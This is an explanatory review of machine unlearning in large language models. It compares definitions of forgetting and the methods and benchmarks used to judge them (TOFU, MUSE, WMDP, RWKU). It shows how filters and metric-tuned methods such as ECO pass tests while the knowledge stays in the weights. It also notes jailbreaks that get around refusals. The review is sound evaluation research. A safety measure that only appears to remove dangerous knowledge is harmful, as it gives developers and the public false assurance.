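# Benchmark overfitting in machine unlearning: do methods tuned to the metrics truly forget?

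## What is machine unlearning, and what would true forgetting be?

Machine unlearning tries to remove something from a trained model, such as the effect of certain training examples or a piece of knowledge, without changing the rest of the model. Early work dealt with fairly small classifiers. Much recent work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These models learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) across huge amounts of text, and they store what they learn in billions of numerical weights.

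Privacy law first motivated machine unlearning. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets individuals demand that a company erase their personal data, and *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) points to comparable laws in the US and China. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) reports that machine learning researchers usually assume this right extends to models already trained on the data, but that the legal question is unsettled. Despite this uncertainty, Italy's data-protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, though *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that a court overturned the fine. Copyright holders have a similar complaint, and several newspapers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of their articles.

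The safety motive for unlearning is to remove knowledge a model may have that would help someone build a bioweapon or break into a computer network, rather than to protect anyone's rights over a document. Developers train models to refuse requests for such knowledge, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the refusals. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) argue that removing dangerous knowledge from a model's weights would offer a stronger assurance than only training the model to refuse.

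The clean solution in all these cases is to delete the offending data and train a new model. For a large model this is usually too expensive, because it discards all the earlier training and thousands of people might each request a deletion. A company could handle the requests in batches, as Bogen and colleagues observe, but it would still have to retrain repeatedly. An engineer also can't delete a record from the model as they would from a database, because no identifiable set of weights holds only that record.

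Researchers usually divide the training data into the forget set, whose effect should be removed, and the retain set, which is the rest. Benchmarks also use these names for test questions about each part, which causes some confusion. Training on all the data produces the original model, which an unlearning method changes into the unlearned model. Training from scratch on the retain set alone produces the retrained model, which shows what would have happened if the developer had never used the forget set.

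Exact unlearning means that the unlearned model and the retrained model come from the same probability distribution. The definition compares distributions because training involves randomness, so two retraining runs on identical data end with different weights. Xu and colleagues stress that matching answers on a finite list of prompts is not enough for exact unlearning. Approximate unlearning requires only that the two distributions be close.

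*Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) describes an exact method, SISA ("sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated"), that takes less computation than full retraining. The developer splits the data into shards, trains one sub-model on each and combines the sub-models. To delete a record, the developer retrains only the sub-model whose shard held it. But the developer has to plan for this before training begins and store many intermediate models. SISA cannot be applied to a language model that was trained without it, which is why nearly all the methods under dispute are approximate.

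### Three aims under one name

A further complication with language models is that a request may not correspond to any known set of training documents. If someone wants a model to forget a celebrity, the relevant facts may have come from thousands of pages that nobody has listed, and outsiders generally cannot see the training data. In *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) conclude that the retrained model cannot serve as a direct reference here. They settle for the looser goal that the model should no longer memorise the forget set and should preserve everything else. Without this reference, "forgetting" can mean at least three things.

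**Influence removal** keeps the original definition. The unlearned model should be nearly indistinguishable from the retrained one. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give a common version of the criterion, borrowed from the theory of differential privacy. For every set S of possible models:

Pr[unlearned model in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model in S] + δ

and the same inequality must hold with the two models swapped. It helps to read S as "the models that some test flags as having seen the forget data". The number ε limits how far the two probabilities can differ as a ratio, and δ is a small extra allowance on top. Suppose ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.001. If a test flags 5% of retrained models, it can flag at most about 5.6% of unlearned ones, so a positive result tells an investigator almost nothing. This has to hold for every conceivable test, including tests nobody has invented yet. With ε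 and δ both at zero, the criterion becomes exact unlearning.

Meeting this criterion can require more than stopping a model from answering questions about the forget set. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who improves a model's general mathematical ability by training it, without permission, on another model's worked solutions. If the owner demands removal, stopping the model from answering those problems is not enough. The model must also lose the general improvement, to the extent that a retrained model would lack it. But if a fact in the forget set also appears in the retain set, a retrained model would learn it, so a correctly unlearned model should keep it.

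**Knowledge removal** concerns the fact itself, whatever data it came from. Deeb and Roger define it with an example. Was the World Health Organization founded in 1948 or in 1949? The right answer is 1948. Now imagine a second world in which the answer is 1949, where the training data say so and the model learns it. Apply the same unlearning method in both worlds. If the method truly removes the fact, nobody should be able to tell from the final weights which world a model came from. In symbols, let Y be the answer, θ the weights after training and U the unlearning method. The requirement is

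I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For a two-way question with equally likely answers it runs from zero to one bit. The weights may still vary by chance, as long as the variation has nothing to do with the answer.

The definition suits only facts that nobody could guess. Anyone who knows roughly what the WHO is can rule out a founding date a million years ago, and unlearning the date won't change that. The definition is also impossible to check directly, because training data comes from only one world. Deeb and Roger estimate the quantity by training the unlearned model further and checking whether related facts come back.

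**Output suppression**, the weakest aim, means that the model stops stating the information though its weights still hold it. It has no comparable formula, because success depends on who is asking and how. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, ranks suppression as the lowest level of unlearning, which works against ordinary prompting by users who see only the outputs. At the next level, the model's internal representations of the material are weaker but partly recoverable. The highest level, true forgetting, would withstand even an attacker with full access to the weights. The survey places most gradient-based methods at the lowest level and describes the highest as an open challenge.

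A model can achieve one of these aims and fail another. In an example from Bogen and colleagues, a developer retrains an image generator from scratch without any of the copyrighted Spiderman pictures. Influence removal is then perfect by definition. But the data may still include snapshots of people in Spiderman costumes at Halloween, so the new model may well draw a recognisable Spiderman. If the developer instead kept the old model and filtered its output, the pictures would mostly stop, but every trace of the copyrighted images would stay in the weights. The filter would probably have to learn what Spiderman looks like, too.

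### The dispute over the word

In a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Yoon and colleagues want to reserve "machine unlearning" for deleting the influence of a precisely specified forget set, judged against a model retrained without that set. They would use terms such as suppression, editing, obfuscation and refusal for other goals, partly because those goals depend on somebody's policy. For example, someone must decide whether forgetting how to make a bomb covers only step-by-step instructions or also the relevant chemistry, and whether a model that forgets that Paris is the capital of France may still say that the Eiffel Tower stands in the capital. Training data cannot settle these questions. They also object that papers often open with the right to deletion and then claim success because the model no longer gives the reference answers, which a model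 that simply refuses would also achieve.

There is a decent case for using the term in its wider sense, and the paper makes much of it. Safety and product teams need models that do not disclose certain information, and methods for this often work without access to the training data. In many deployments disclosure is the main risk, so not answering may be good enough. Retraining a frontier model for comparison is rarely feasible, and the retrained model may not be what anyone wants, since it can invent a false answer where the original gave the true one, or still answer correctly using information from other sources. The word is also already in wide use, so qualifiers such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning" might separate the meanings with less disruption.

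Yoon and colleagues grant most of this. They reply that a goal doesn't change because it is hard to reach, and they would accept qualifiers that bind an author to a stated guarantee and a matching baseline. They seem plainly right about evidence. Their case about the word itself is weaker, partly because their list of alternatives has no real place for what Deeb and Roger want, which is to remove a fact from the weights, whatever its source. That is different from deleting a dataset or restricting what a model may say. A biosecurity team would gain little from matching the retrained model perfectly if the retained textbooks taught the same dangerous method.

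Common usage conflates the two aims. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), a software framework for comparing methods, defines unlearning as eliminating the influence of the forget set in order to remove the associated capabilities. But as the Spiderman case shows, eliminating that influence does not guarantee that the model loses the capabilities.

### How the methods work

Most methods that change the weights train the model further for a short time. They combine a forget loss, which pushes the model away from the forget set, with a retain loss, which preserves the rest of its behaviour. Families of these methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

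Gradient ascent is the simplest. A language model's normal loss on a text is −Σ log p(token | preceding tokens), which is small when the model found each token likely, and normal training makes it smaller. Gradient ascent reverses the sign and makes the loss on the forget set larger, so that the forgotten text becomes improbable. The loss has no upper limit, so nothing in the objective signals when to stop. Lizzo and Heck call such methods notoriously unstable at scale and note the damage they often do to unrelated abilities. Gradient difference adds a counterweight, ordinary training on the retain set:

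total loss = −(loss on forget set) + α × (loss on retain set)

The coefficient α sets how much the retain set counts, and at α = 0 the method is gradient ascent again.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) borrows from the techniques that teach a chatbot to prefer one answer to another. It treats the forget-set answers as dispreferred and lowers their probability relative to what the original model gave them. The updates weaken once an answer has become much less likely than it was under the original model, so the model collapses far more slowly than under gradient ascent. At one extreme setting of its temperature parameter, NPO becomes gradient ascent. A simplified version, SimNPO, drops the comparison with the original model and uses the answer's log-probability divided by the answer's length.

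RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) changes the model's internal activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. It trains the model so that forget-set text produces activations at a chosen layer close to cu, where u is a fixed random direction and c is a constant. The forget loss is, up to a constant factor, the average of ‖z − cu‖², where z is the activation at each token. A retain loss keeps the activations for other text near their original values. Shkabrii and colleagues illustrate the effect with an invented author whose father was a florist and whose mother was a game developer. If every activation reaches the random target, the later layers receive the same input for both parents, so the model has to answer questions about either parent's job the same way. A retrained model would not have this constraint and might make up two different jobs.

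Other methods train the model towards a new answer, using the ordinary loss and changing only the text. The new text may be a refusal, "I don't know" or a plausible substitute. Deeb and Roger tested a crude variant that takes a multiple-choice question, turns each wrong option into a plain sentence and trains the model on all of them. Such training teaches the model to say something else, but it may not erase the old answer.

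Filters don't change the model's weights. They may search a question or an answer for forbidden names, use a classifier to spot questions on a forbidden topic, or add instructions to the prompt. They can work well in a product whose owner controls all access, but they don't stop anyone who has the weights. Dorna and colleagues also doubt that filters scale as deletion requests accumulate.

### Three forms of benchmark overfitting

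A benchmark scores methods on one of the aims, and a method overfits the benchmark when its score improves without a matching improvement in forgetting. This can happen through the test questions, the metric's formula, or the way researchers tune and select their models. It is useful to distinguish the three because their remedies differ.

Overfitting to the **test questions** means that a method exploits something peculiar to the items on the test. In *Position*, another position paper, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) built a deliberately silly example for TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. Nearly every question or answer in TOFU contains the author's full name, so they wrote a filter that searches for the names on the forget list and replaces the output with an apology, without changing the model's weights. When the task was to forget 10% of the authors, the filter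 withheld 99.7% of the forget-set answers, missing one item that gave only a surname, and left every retain-set answer correct.

They also found an accidental case in ECO, a published method that used a classifier to spot the hazardous questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge. The testing software put a header naming the subject above each question, and the harmless subjects tended to have "college" in their names. The classifier had learned to look for that word, and without the header its accuracy fell to 37%, worse than guessing. This can happen without anyone cheating, because if a benchmark has no separate questions for development, anyone who builds a filter will end up looking at the test questions.

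Weight-changing methods can overfit in the same way when researchers score them on the same examples they used for unlearning. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied models that handle both images and text, and held some examples back from unlearning. In a representative run, the model did worse on the forget examples it had trained on than on unseen examples of the same concepts, so it had partly learned to fail on particular pictures.

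A method overfitted to the **formula of the metric** can still score well when every test question is replaced. Many benchmarks score forgetting with ROUGE, which counts the overlap in wording between the model's answer and a reference answer, and treat a lower value as better. A model that refuses every question on the topic scores close to zero, however the questions are worded. Yoon and colleagues point out that the retrained model would score higher, because even an ignorant answer shares some words with the right one. The refusing model therefore gets a better score than the model it should resemble. Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, found that some unlearning methods for image classifiers score well on output-based metrics by changing little more than the final classifying layer, while the features underneath stay close to those of the original model.

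**Tuning and selection** can cause overfitting even when the method itself isn't designed to exploit the benchmark. Every method has settings, such as the learning rate, the weight on the retain loss and the number of training steps, and researchers try many combinations and report the best. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) describes choosing settings for low accuracy on the forget set and high accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge. For one method, the search covered seven values of a steering coefficient and two learning rates, and the chosen values differed between biology and cybersecurity. Benchmarks like WMDP also report forget-set accuracy. If hiding the answers is easier than removing them, this kind of search will favour whichever run hides them best.

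Comparing methods without tuning their settings can also mislead. Chew and colleagues compared RMU at the same learning rates with KL Min, a variant of gradient ascent that penalises drift from the original model on the retain set. RMU did clearly better at 0.00001, where KL Min seemed useless, but KL Min did far better at 0.00005. A fair comparison therefore has to tune each method separately, but Shkabrii and colleagues note that which method ranks first can then depend on the selection criterion.

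Some researchers set aside data for choosing between candidate models. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) uses 15% of its evaluation data for validation and 85% for the final test. One gradient-difference baseline alone supplied ten candidates, from two values of its weighting parameter and a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. A split like this guards against choosing a model that was merely lucky on particular questions, but it doesn't help if the score is a poor measure of forgetting, because researchers use the same score to choose the model and to evaluate it.

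## What do the standard benchmarks measure?

How well a score measures forgetting depends on how the benchmark produces it. Thaker and colleagues divide a typical benchmark into four parts: a starting model, data that the unlearning method may train on, test questions about what the model should forget or keep, and metrics that score the model's answers. Some benchmarks supply no forget data, and several offer no retrained model for comparison, which limits what their scores can show.

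### TOFU

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses invented facts so that the researchers know exactly where the model learned each one. GPT-4 made up 200 authors and wrote 20 questions and answers about each, or 4,000 pairs in all. The prompt fixed details such as each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' jobs. A looser prompt in an early trial had produced authors who were mostly born in the 1970s and whose book titles often included "echoes" and "whispers", details that another language model might have guessed without any training on the authors.

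The benchmark works as follows:

1. Researchers fine-tune a language model (train it a little further) on all 4,000 pairs. This gives the original model. In this step the ROUGE score of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, rose from 0.36 to 0.98, so it learned the answers almost word for word.
2. They choose 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors as the forget set. That means 2, 10 or 20 authors, with 40, 200 or 400 questions.
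3. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same language model on the remaining authors only. This is the retrained model. It costs little, because the invented authors played no part in the expensive earlier training.
4. They apply an unlearning method to the original model, compare the result with the retrained model on the forget questions, and check what else it still knows.

The comparison rests on the truth ratio, which measures how likely a model finds false answers relative to the true one. For every question, GPT-4 reworded the right answer and wrote five wrong answers on the same template. If the right answer is that Carmen Montenegro mainly writes historical fiction, a wrong one puts "romance" in the same sentence. For a question q, the truth ratio is

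R(q) = [average over the wrong answers of P(wrong answer | q)^(1/length)] ÷ P(reworded right answer | q)^(1/length)

where length is the number of tokens in the answer. The exponent keeps long answers from looking improbable merely because they are long. Suppose the reworded right answer gets 0.6 on this scale and the wrong answers average 0.3. The ratio is then 0.5, and the model still leans towards the truth. A model that has never come across Montenegro has little reason to lean either way, so its ratio should usually be closer to 1. TOFU uses a reworded answer because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact sentence in the training data. A model can stop reciting that sentence and still prefer the truth, and the truth ratio can pick this up.

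Each model now has one truth ratio per forget question. To calculate forget quality, researchers compare the two models' ratios with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Let F(x) be the share of a model's truth ratios that are no greater than x. The test looks for the largest gap between the two models' curves:

D = maximum over x of |F_unlearned(x) − F_retrained(x)|

It converts D into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. Forget quality is this p-value, so higher is better.

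Model utility covers everything the model should keep. It combines nine numbers, from three scores on each of three sets of questions. The questions concern the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts about the world, and so move gradually away from the forgotten material. The scores are the probability of the right answer, ROUGE, and 1 − R (or zero, if R is above 1). TOFU takes their harmonic mean:

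model utility = 9 ÷ (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/s₉)

A single low score lowers model utility much more than it lowers an ordinary average. If eight of the nine scores are 0.9 and the ninth is 0.05, the average is 0.81, but model utility is 0.31.

Maini and colleagues tried gradient ascent and three other simple methods, and none did well on both measures. On the larger splits, the models that reached high forget quality became unusable. When asked about an author's plans, one unlearned Llama model started a plausible sentence and then repeated the word "running".

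### How much does a high forget quality prove?

A low p-value is evidence that two distributions differ, while a high one means only that the test detected no clear difference, which is the usual result when there is little data. For example, six heads in ten coin tosses don't show whether the coin is biased or fair.

The formula for the test makes the problem concrete. With n truth ratios from one model and m from the other, the test reports a difference at significance level α when

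D > √(−½ ln(α/2)) × √((n + m)/(nm))

At the usual 5% level, the first factor is 1.358. On the 1% split, n and m are both 40, so the second factor is √(80/1600) = 0.224 and the limit is 0.304. The two curves can therefore differ by 12 questions out of 40 and the unlearned model still passes. For example, four-fifths of its truth ratios could lie below some value, compared with half of the retrained model's. With 400 questions per model, the limit falls to 0.096.

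| Split | Forget questions | Limit on the gap at the 5% level | p-value for a gap of 0.10 | p-value for a gap of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 0.304 | 0.99 | 0.054 |
| 5% | 200 | 0.136 | 0.27 | below 0.000001 |
| 10% | 400 | 0.096 | 0.04 | below 0.000001 |

A gap of 0.10 gives a nearly perfect score on the smallest split and a failing score on the largest. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports a forget quality of 0.99 on the 1% split and notes that this is close to the maximum of 1. But that split has only 40 questions, so a gap of 0.10 produces the same score. The two models may be more alike than that, but 40 questions are too few to show it.

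A gap of 0.30 is also large by TOFU's own standards. On the 400 questions of the 10% split, which cover 20 authors, Maini and colleagues compared a Llama-2-7B trained on every author with one retrained without those 20. They got a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹, which corresponds to a gap of roughly 0.33. So a model can pass on the 1% split with a gap nearly as large as the one between these two models.

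In practice, none of the four baseline methods reached even 0.05 on the small split, so their gaps there must have been wider than 0.30. A low score on 40 questions is therefore informative, but a high one is weak evidence that two models are similar. That evidence is probably even weaker than the formula suggests, because the 40 questions concern only two people and the answers about each are hardly independent. Anyone who wants to claim that two models match should use the 10% split.

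Forget quality is relevant to influence removal because it uses the retrained model as its reference. But it checks one quantity for one pair of models, while the formal criterion covers every possible test on the whole distribution of models. Maini and colleagues acknowledge this gap, noting that a model that produces gibberish may assign similarly low probabilities to right and wrong answers, which gives it truth ratios like those of a model that never saw the data. They rely on model utility to detect such a model, which works if the damage spreads to other topics but not if the model produces gibberish only about the forgotten authors. TOFU's simpler scores on the forget set, ROUGE and the probability of the stored answer, mainly measure output suppression.

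### MUSE

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue in *MUSE* that question answering alone misses much of what the data owner would want. Their benchmark uses longer, real texts, taken from BBC news articles published after August 2023 and the Harry Potter books. As in TOFU, they fine-tune a model that has not seen the texts, so they can also build a retrained model.

MUSE has six criteria. The data's owner wants a model that doesn't reproduce the text, can't answer questions about it and doesn't reveal that the text was in the training data. The company running the model wants it to keep its other knowledge, and wants unlearning to work for large forget sets and repeated deletion requests.

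To test reproduction, Lee and colleagues give the model the opening of a passage and use ROUGE to compare its continuation with the real one. They also use ROUGE to score its answers to questions about the text. The privacy criterion uses membership inference, a statistical test for whether a text was in the training data. The AUC of such a test measures how well it separates the forget set from similar texts that the model never saw, with 0.5 meaning no better than chance. The score is

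privacy leakage = (AUC_unlearned − AUC_retrained) ÷ AUC_retrained

and the ideal is zero. A large negative value means the forget set still looks familiar to the model. A large positive value means it looks stranger than text the model has never seen, which also gives it away.

The news results illustrate Yoon and colleagues' objection to rewarding the lowest ROUGE score. The retrained model scored 20.8 out of 100 for reproduction and 33.1 on the questions, while gradient ascent without a retain loss scored zero on both. Lee and colleagues treat scores below the retrained model's as successful forgetting, so gradient ascent does very well on both criteria. But it also scored zero on questions about the retain set, which means the model had stopped working.

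The reproduction and question scores therefore mainly measure output suppression. The privacy leakage score is best when the unlearned model matches the retrained model, so it is the part of MUSE aimed most directly at influence removal. It relies on a membership test, and how much such a test can establish is a separate question.

### Benchmarks without a retrained model

TOFU and MUSE can provide a retrained model because researchers put the forget data into the model themselves. Dorna and colleagues contrast them with open-ended benchmarks, where the task is to remove a whole subject from an existing model. WMDP, RWKU and Who's Harry Potter are open-ended benchmarks.

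**WMDP** (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) tests models for dangerous knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) describes 4,157 questions written by experts: 1,520 on biosecurity, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry. The questions cost over $200,000 to develop. Publishing the most dangerous facts would have helped attackers, so the experts asked about related knowledge, such as an earlier step or one component of a weapon. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. The model's answer is the letter to which it gives the highest probability.

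The unlearning method has no access to the test questions. It trains on biology papers or on documents from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, with Wikipedia text as retain data. Li and colleagues test what the model has kept with MMLU and MT-Bench, a test of conversation. Their own method, CUT, was a forerunner of RMU. It lowered the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 65.5% to 29.3% on biosecurity and from 42.9% to 24.9% on cybersecurity. Average MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but the losses were large in virology and computer security, the MMLU subjects closest to the forgotten material.

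WMDP is meant to test whether knowledge has been removed, but low accuracy alone shows only that the model no longer picks the right multiple-choice answer. Li and colleagues reason that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. That inference is sensible for a model that nobody has tried to make fail, but after unlearning, the model may still have the knowledge and merely suppress it in its output. Li and colleagues recognise this, so they also searched the model's internal activations for remaining knowledge. Many later users of the benchmark report only the accuracy.

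Papers commonly mark lower WMDP accuracy as better, as *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) does. But a model without the tested knowledge should score about 25% by guessing. A score far below that would suggest that the model hasn't fully forgotten, because it needs some information about the right answers to avoid them so reliably.

**RWKU** ("real-world knowledge unlearning") tests whether a model can be made to forget a famous person. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) chose 200 people with widely read Wikipedia pages. The benchmark supplies the person's name and a model, but no forget or retain data, because it is hard to trace where a model learned about a celebrity. If a method needs training text, the original model can generate it.

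The test has 13,131 questions about the targets. Of these, 2,879 are plain questions, 3,268 are sentences with a blank to fill, and 6,984 use one of nine methods to draw out the answer, such as giving the model a role to play, asking in another language or describing the person and asking for the name. Another 11,379 questions check neighbouring facts. After unlearning Stephen King, a model should no longer be able to name the author of *The Shining*, but it should still be able to name the actor who played Jack Torrance in the film. The test scores answers with ROUGE, and lower scores are better on questions about the targets.

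A model's score can vary greatly with the type of question. Jin and colleagues trained Llama 3 to say that it did not know the answer to questions about a target person. Its score fell from 76.4 to 13.4 on plain questions, but only from 85.9 to 72.7 on fill-in-the-blank sentences. The best overall result on that model came from instructing it to behave as if it had forgotten the person, without changing its weights. This lowered the average score on the forget questions from 79.6 to 12.8, while the next best method got 26.2. So although RWKU is about knowledge removal, its main scores measure output suppression, with more varied questions than most benchmarks use. It also includes membership inference tests, but has no retrained model as a reference for their results.

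**Who's Harry Potter** is the oldest of these benchmarks. In *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), Eldan and Russinovich tried to make a language model forget the Harry Potter books. According to *Harry Potter is Still Here!* (2025), their unlearning data combined the series with online discussions and blog posts, 3.1 million tokens in total. They tested the model with 300 prompts about the books, had GPT-4 grade the responses from 0 to 5, and used standard tests of reasoning and general knowledge to check the model's other abilities. When completing a sentence about Harry's two best friends, the model named Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger before unlearning and "a talking cat and a dragon" afterwards.

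The grades depend only on what the model writes, so they measure output suppression, even though the result looks like forgetting. They also can't show what a model trained without the books would have written. Some later studies replace this missing reference model with ICLM-7B, whose training data didn't include the books.

Researchers disagree about whether celebrities and bestsellers make good targets. Maini and colleagues doubt that forgetting someone who appears throughout the training data has a clear meaning, and they expect deletion requests to come mostly from private individuals who appear in a few documents. Jin and colleagues object that TOFU requires training the model on facts just before removing them, and they prefer to test knowledge that models already have. TOFU is the better test of influence removal because it has a known source and a proper reference. But success at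 removing facts learned in a brief fine-tuning run may not carry over to facts that appeared thousands of times in a model's main training, a limitation that Maini and colleagues also list.

### Scores for image classifiers

Research on image classifiers uses different scores. Papers usually report accuracy on the forget images, the retain images and new test images, often with the result of a membership inference test and the running time. The target for each accuracy is the retrained model's value, which can be far from zero even on the forget images. If the forget set is a random sample of cat photos, a retrained model still recognises most of them because it learned about cats from the other photos. An unlearned model that got them all wrong would reveal that they had been deleted. If the forget set instead contains every cat photo, the retrained model never learns the label "cat", so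 the target is zero.

Comparing these scores with those of a model retrained without the forgotten data helps show whether a method removed that data's influence, but matching accuracy is weak evidence. Two models can label the same images correctly with very different confidence. They can also differ internally, as Kim and colleagues found for unlearning methods that changed little beyond the final layer.

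A machine unlearning competition at the NeurIPS 2023 conference used a more demanding approach. According to Maini and colleagues, the proposed evaluation compares the outputs of many unlearned models with those of many retrained models, one example at a time, and uses membership inference attacks to tell the two groups apart. This is much closer to the formal definition of unlearning, though it still examines only outputs. It also requires more than 500 copies of the model, which is feasible for a small classifier but not for a large language model, so TOFU uses one model of each kind.

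### How widely researchers rely on these benchmarks

Thaker and colleagues surveyed 72 papers from 2024 in a public collection of work on language-model unlearning. Of these, 82% evaluated their methods with separate forget and retain questions, and TOFU and WMDP alone appeared in 31%. The five most popular forget sets accounted for almost half of the evaluations, and papers using them received over 80% of the citations. This concentration is striking, though Thaker and colleagues note that the people who maintain the collection may have favoured certain kinds of work.

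Recent papers still rely on the same few benchmarks. In 2025, Dorna and colleagues described TOFU, MUSE and WMDP as the three most cited and used benchmarks. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the "de facto testbed" for language models. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) uses TOFU's three original splits, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) judges a new method by its accuracy on WMDP and MMLU. That paper's WMDP experiments use Phi-1.5 and Zephyr-7B, two small models from 2023. Keeping to the same models makes methods easier to compare, but it leaves open whether the results apply to the much larger models now in use.

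The benchmarks' creators warned against relying on them too heavily. Li and colleagues wrote that testing on WMDP alone "may yield a false sense of model safety after unlearning". Eldan and Russinovich cautioned that their evaluation "could potentially be blind to more adversarial means of extracting information". Maini and colleagues said of TOFU that "not all scenarios are covered". Lee and colleagues noted that MUSE doesn't test whether someone could recover the data from a model's internal activations. Jin and colleagues said RWKU's main limitation is its reliance on famous people.

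Thaker and colleagues complain that such caveats are too vague for a reader to know which conclusions a score does support. The complaint is fair for some caveats, but the warning about WMDP is quite specific, and Thaker and colleagues cite four papers that still tested unlearning on WMDP alone.

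## How can a method pass a benchmark and leave the information in place?

A model can pass most of these tests if something recognises the forget questions and spoils only their answers. The name search described earlier is the crudest example. When Thaker and colleagues ran it on TOFU's smaller splits, it withheld every forget-set answer, although the model still contained all the information it had before. The search never interfered with TOFU's questions about real authors and world facts, because those questions don't mention the invented authors.

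Forget quality would expose this trick. The filter blocks every answer that contains a forbidden name, right or wrong, so both get a probability of zero and the truth ratio becomes zero divided by zero. A retrained model also wouldn't answer every question with the same apology. But according to Yoon and colleagues, several later papers that use TOFU leave out the retrained model and only check whether the right answers have disappeared.

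### Sorting the questions

ECO, short for "embedding-corrupted prompts", does well even on forget quality. In *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) train a small language model as a classifier that estimates the probability that a prompt concerns the forget set. If the estimate is above a threshold, ECO corrupts the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the model's input. It leaves other prompts unchanged. Changing the first number in each list is enough to disrupt the answer, and the main model's weights stay the same.

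A single number, σ, sets the strength of the corruption. Liu and colleagues choose it to minimise

d(σ) = average over the metrics of |score with corruption σ − estimated score of the retrained model|

On a four-option test, for example, the second score can be set at 25%. The search tries σ a little higher and a little lower, by an amount μ, and moves towards the smaller gap with step size η:

new σ = σ − η × [d(σ + μ) − d(σ − μ)] ÷ 2μ

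ECO therefore fits the metrics directly, without removing anything from the weights. One version had a forget quality close to 1 on all three TOFU splits, with no loss of model utility. On WMDP, ECO lowered Zephyr-7B's biosecurity accuracy from 64.2% to 24.7%, while its MMLU accuracy stayed at 58.9%. RMU, a standard unlearning method that does change the weights, did worse on both measures, with 29.7% and 57.5%. ECO had a similar effect on DeepSeek-V2-Chat, a 236-billion-parameter model, whose biosecurity accuracy fell from 76.5% to 23.2%.

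Those WMDP scores depend on how well the classifier sorts the questions, and in ECO's first version the word "college" in the test software's header helped it do so. Liu and colleagues have since revised the paper. The classifier now trains on synthetic questions and doesn't see the real WMDP questions until the final test. This is an improvement, but the prompt template, which they also use to train the classifier, still begins with a line naming the subject, and a classifier could still use that line to sort the questions.

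Thaker and colleagues built a WMDP classifier to see how a filter would do without such help. When they trained it on WMDP's unlearning documents, it did no better than chance on the test questions, probably because scraped articles look nothing like multiple-choice questions. They then trained it on half of the test questions and scored it on the other half. Biosecurity accuracy fell from 63.7% to 31.7%, almost level with RMU's 31.2%, but cybersecurity accuracy fell only from 44.0% to 39.8%. The filter did less damage than RMU to neighbouring subjects, scoring 49.4% in virology and 66.0% in computer security, against 25.9% and 45.0% for RMU.

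So filters can work on questions they have never seen, as long as their training questions resemble the test questions. WMDP supplies no such training questions. Sorting questions is easier on TOFU because its forget questions are the same data the method has to forget, so Liu and colleagues could train their TOFU classifier on the whole forget set within the rules.

### Questions that belong to both sets

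Sorting works because each benchmark question belongs entirely to the forget set or the retain set, but real questions often involve both. *BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, gives the example of someone asking whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraines. Botox is an ordinary medicine, but it is also botulinum toxin, which can serve as a biological weapon.

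Thaker and colleagues tested the simplest kind of mixture by joining two TOFU questions into one prompt. The first asked for the author born in Astana on 7 February 1952 (Nikolai Abilov, from the forget set), and the second asked for the author born in Accra on 17 July 1953 (Adwoa Ampomah, from the retain set). A retrained model named Ampomah correctly and gave a vague, wrong answer about Abilov. A model trained to prefer refusals over the forget-set answers replied only that it wasn't sure it could help. ECO's classifier labeled the whole prompt a retain question, so the model named both authors, even though it was supposed to have forgotten Abilov.

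ECO more often made the opposite mistake and treated the whole pair as a forget question. Both methods therefore answered retain questions much less accurately when they were paired with a forget question. Gradient ascent had done worse than the other two on retain questions asked alone, but pairing hardly affected it. A ranking based on separate questions would not show this advantage.

*BLUR* extends the test to Who's Harry Potter, WMDP and RWKU. Hu and colleagues used ROUGE to measure how much of the original model's answer to a retain question survived in the unlearned model's answer. On RWKU, pairing the retain question with a forget question lowered this score from 0.249 to 0.092 for gradient ascent and from 0.191 to 0.053 for NPO. These drops probably overstate the damage, because the original model may also word its answer differently when given two questions, and there is no matching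 score for it. In one of the paper's examples, the original model states Euler's theorem quite differently when a question about norovirus comes first.

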